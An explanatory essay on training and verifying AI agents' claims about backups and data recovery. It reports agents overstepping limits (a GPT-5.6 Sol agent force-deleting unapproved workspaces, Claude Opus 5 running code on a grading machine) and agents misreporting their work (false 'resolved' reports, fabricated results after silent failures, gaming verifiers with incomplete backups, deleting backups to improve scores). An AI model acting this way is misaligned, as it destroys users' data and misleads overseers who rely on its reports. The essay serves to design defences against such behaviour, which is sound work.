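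Che and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model with short factual questions. On 500 questions that it usually answered correctly, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The collapse did not occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A larger model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

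An agent trained to report on backups might learn to write "untested" every time. If 80% of backups work, and a correct claim earns 1 point while a false one loses 9, always claiming "recoverable" earns 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 on average. The "untested" reports would be true, but only because the agent had stopped testing.

The training algorithm can also change the penalty. Some algorithms compare a group of attempts at the same task and rescale their rewards. If only one attempt in the group gives an answer, the rescaling makes its penalty equally strong whether the trainer set it at 1 or 9. An intended threshold of 90% then becomes 50%.

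### Rewarding the report and the backup separately

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training and state its confidence, then deciding afterwards how much confidence an answer needs. They score the confidence by squared error. For a restore, the loss is the squared difference between the stated probability that it works and the result, which is 1 if it works and 0 if it fails.

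For an agent that is 70% sure, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 0.5 gives 0.25 and stating 1 gives 0.30, so the agent's expected loss is lowest when it states its actual confidence.

But squared error alone can also reward bad work. An agent that correctly reports a 30% chance that its backup works has an expected loss of 0.21. If it deletes the backup and reports a probability of zero, its loss is zero. Che and colleagues prove a general version of this result for question answering. They show that a model with less than a 50% chance of being right can improve its score by becoming less accurate and honestly reporting it. They fix this by adding a reward for correct answers that is larger than the weight on the confidence score.

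Training can score an agent's report about a backup separately from the backup itself. The report score depends only on accuracy, so a true report that "this dump is broken" earns as much as a true report that "this dump works". The work score depends on whether the verifier can restore the data, whatever the agent reported. If a working backup earns 2 points and a report earns 1 minus its squared error, an agent whose backup has a 30% chance of working, and who reports that probability, can expect 0.6 + 0.79 = 1.39 points. If it deleted the backup and accurately reported that no working backup existed, it would get 1 point.

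This combination worked in Che and colleagues' experiments. The share of questions that the small model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to around 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers read the model's confidence from its internal state instead of its words, and they used only short factual questions, which are much simpler than a written report on a database.

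### Incident-Arena's test of false reports

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) includes a verifier that tests agents' repairs on running systems. Its 20 tasks give agents an hour to fix faults in realistic business software. After the agent finishes, the verifier sends the software fresh traffic for three minutes and measures errors and delays. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, checks that protected data is intact, and fails any repair outside the permitted scope. For each task, the researchers confirm that a scripted correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. A verifier for recovery claims would need the same two checks, confirming that a backup known to be good passes and one known to be bad fails.

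The researchers altered one task to test whether a false report could get past the verifier. An outside process that the agent could not reach restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. They ran one agent configuration 17 times on each version of the task. On the ordinary version, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. On the altered version, it reported the fault resolved in 11 runs and unresolved in six.

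Each of the 11 false reports followed a test that briefly succeeded before the fault returned. The agents were overconfident, but they did not hide a fault they had seen persist. The checks on the running system rejected all 11 reports. Fu and colleagues present this as evidence about the verifier, not the agents, which is reasonable because the experiment used one configuration and an artificial fault.

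The six accurate reports can't have passed either, because the system was still broken. A test of repairs should fail them, but using the same result as a training reward would give an agent no reason to prefer the accurate report. Scoring the report separately would give the agent that reason.

Repairs that fail later are common in the ordinary tasks too. Of 3,000 runs, 1,948 failed. In 782 of those failures, the repair was in place when the agent declared it finished but did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger. A recovery verifier should similarly wait, restart the restored database and check again.

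### What people want after an agent causes harm

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (April 2026) asked in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* what an agent should do once it has caused damage. They had a language model invent 775 harmful incidents and write recovery plans for each. They drew up eight criteria, including speed, focus, side effects and communication, from 20 people's explanations of which plans they preferred.

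Another 230 people compared 1,130 pairs of plans. They tended to prefer the faster and more focused plan, and the less comprehensive one if the other ratings were equal. Agreement between people who rated the same pair was low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. Each task begins after an agent has done something harmful, such as exposing personal data or corrupting files, and allows 15 or 50 steps to respond. They compared three systems based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One acted directly. The other two first wrote ten plans and had another model choose between them. That model was GPT-4.1 with the eight criteria in one system and a small model trained on people's choices in the other.

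Human judges compared recordings of the systems in pairs. On an Elo-style scale, the system with the trained chooser scored 120 points higher than the one that acted directly, which means judges would prefer it about 67% of the time. The system with the written criteria scored 75 points higher than the direct agent, so judges would prefer it about 61% of the time.

These results show which response people liked, not whether the data was restored. Since people preferred speed to thoroughness, a reward based on their choices might even discourage slow restore tests.

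Li and colleagues also used an automated judge, whose instructions say that after permanent damage the agent should document the extent of the loss, explain it to the user, preserve logs and other evidence, prevent a repeat, and secure whatever remains. A verifier could check the agent's list of losses against the saved starting state. But the instructions apply if "the agent determines that harm cannot be reversed", and the judge receives only a written summary of what the agent did. An agent that gave up on recoverable files could therefore write a careful account of their loss and score well. In training, the verifier should try the remaining recovery routes before giving any credit for such an account.

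### How an agent could score well anyway

An agent could avoid penalties by leaving recovery out of its report. The verifier can prevent this by comparing the starting and final states, listing everything the agent deleted or overwrote, and requiring the agent to state whether each item can be recovered. A missing statement would then receive the same penalty as a false one.

Vague claims are harder to score. "A backup should be available if needed" might mean that a file exists or that someone has restored it. A fixed form with fields for the file, the route, the account and the result of any test would help. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested a structured format for responses after a tool had failed. Across six models and 3,600 responses, false reports of success fell from 22.8% to 9.3% with a plain request for transparency, and to 0.8% with the structured format. The study changed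 the models' instructions, not their training, and a model under pressure to score well might learn to fill in the form falsely. A test restore would still catch a false claim that the backup works.

If a language model has to interpret free text instead, its interpretation affects the reward. Fu and colleagues used four models to check the same 2,272 runs for signs of cheating. One flagged 15.0% of them and another 68.3%. Interpreting a sentence about a backup is probably easier than detecting cheating, but trainers would need to measure how much models disagree.

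An agent could also learn to make incomplete backups that pass the verifier's checks. If the verifier always counts the orders and looks up the shop's first one, the agent could save 120,000 rows with the right numbers but only the first order complete. Trainers can make this harder by checking different records each time and keeping the choice secret. They also have to prevent the agent from accessing the verifier. In an early version of one Incident-Arena task, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the grading machine. Hiding the checks may not be enough if a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, a behavior that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses in one section.

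If deleting a volume from a simulated hosting company always destroys the data, the agent will learn to call such deletions irreversible. Cursor's agent called its deletion irreversible in the PocketOS case, but the hosting company recovered the data. If simulated support staff always find a copy, the agent will learn to promise one. Trainers should vary the outcome, so that until someone has asked the hosting company, the agent's best report is that it has not asked.

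The simulation also needs failures that produce no error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents honestly report failures they are told about, and that most of the invented results it measured came from failures with no sign in the input. An agent trained only on failures that produce error messages could appear honest without learning to open a backup file.

Cost may be the largest practical obstacle. In *Incident-Arena*, model usage cost an average of $0.81 to $6.27 per run, depending on the model, and each run also needed a fresh cloud machine. If training took 100,000 runs and each required one 12-minute restore, the restores alone would use 20,000 machine-hours. Trainers could reduce the cost by using small databases, making copies that share unchanged data with the original, and running restores for only a random sample of claims. Sampling would work as long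 as the agent couldn't predict which claims the verifier would test.

### Related training and evaluations

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' data even without the extra cautionary instructions it gave earlier models. To test this, OpenAI places users' changes where an agent could easily overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.83 for avoiding this, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both scored only 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly.

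The later card for GPT-6 Astra covers both actions and reports. In simulated workplace tasks, Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of cases, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates were 0.0% when the models also had instructions on when to ask for approval. A separate coding test counts misleading final reports, including false claims that the agent completed or verified something. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke such reports, so the rates don't represent ordinary use.

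Like FaithDetector, the coding test could miss a useless backup that an agent honestly reported making, because the card describes no attempt to restore one. Research on long-running agents has a similar gap. Ding and colleagues found no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent in the work they surveyed and concluded that researchers often claim recoverability but rarely demonstrate it.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case from the GPT-5.6 card that shows how scoring actions differs from scoring claims. A user had approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and force-deleted their coding workspaces. Work not committed to Git may have been lost. A test of destructive actions would count the deletion as a failure, but only a search for surviving copies could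 establish whether the work was recoverable.
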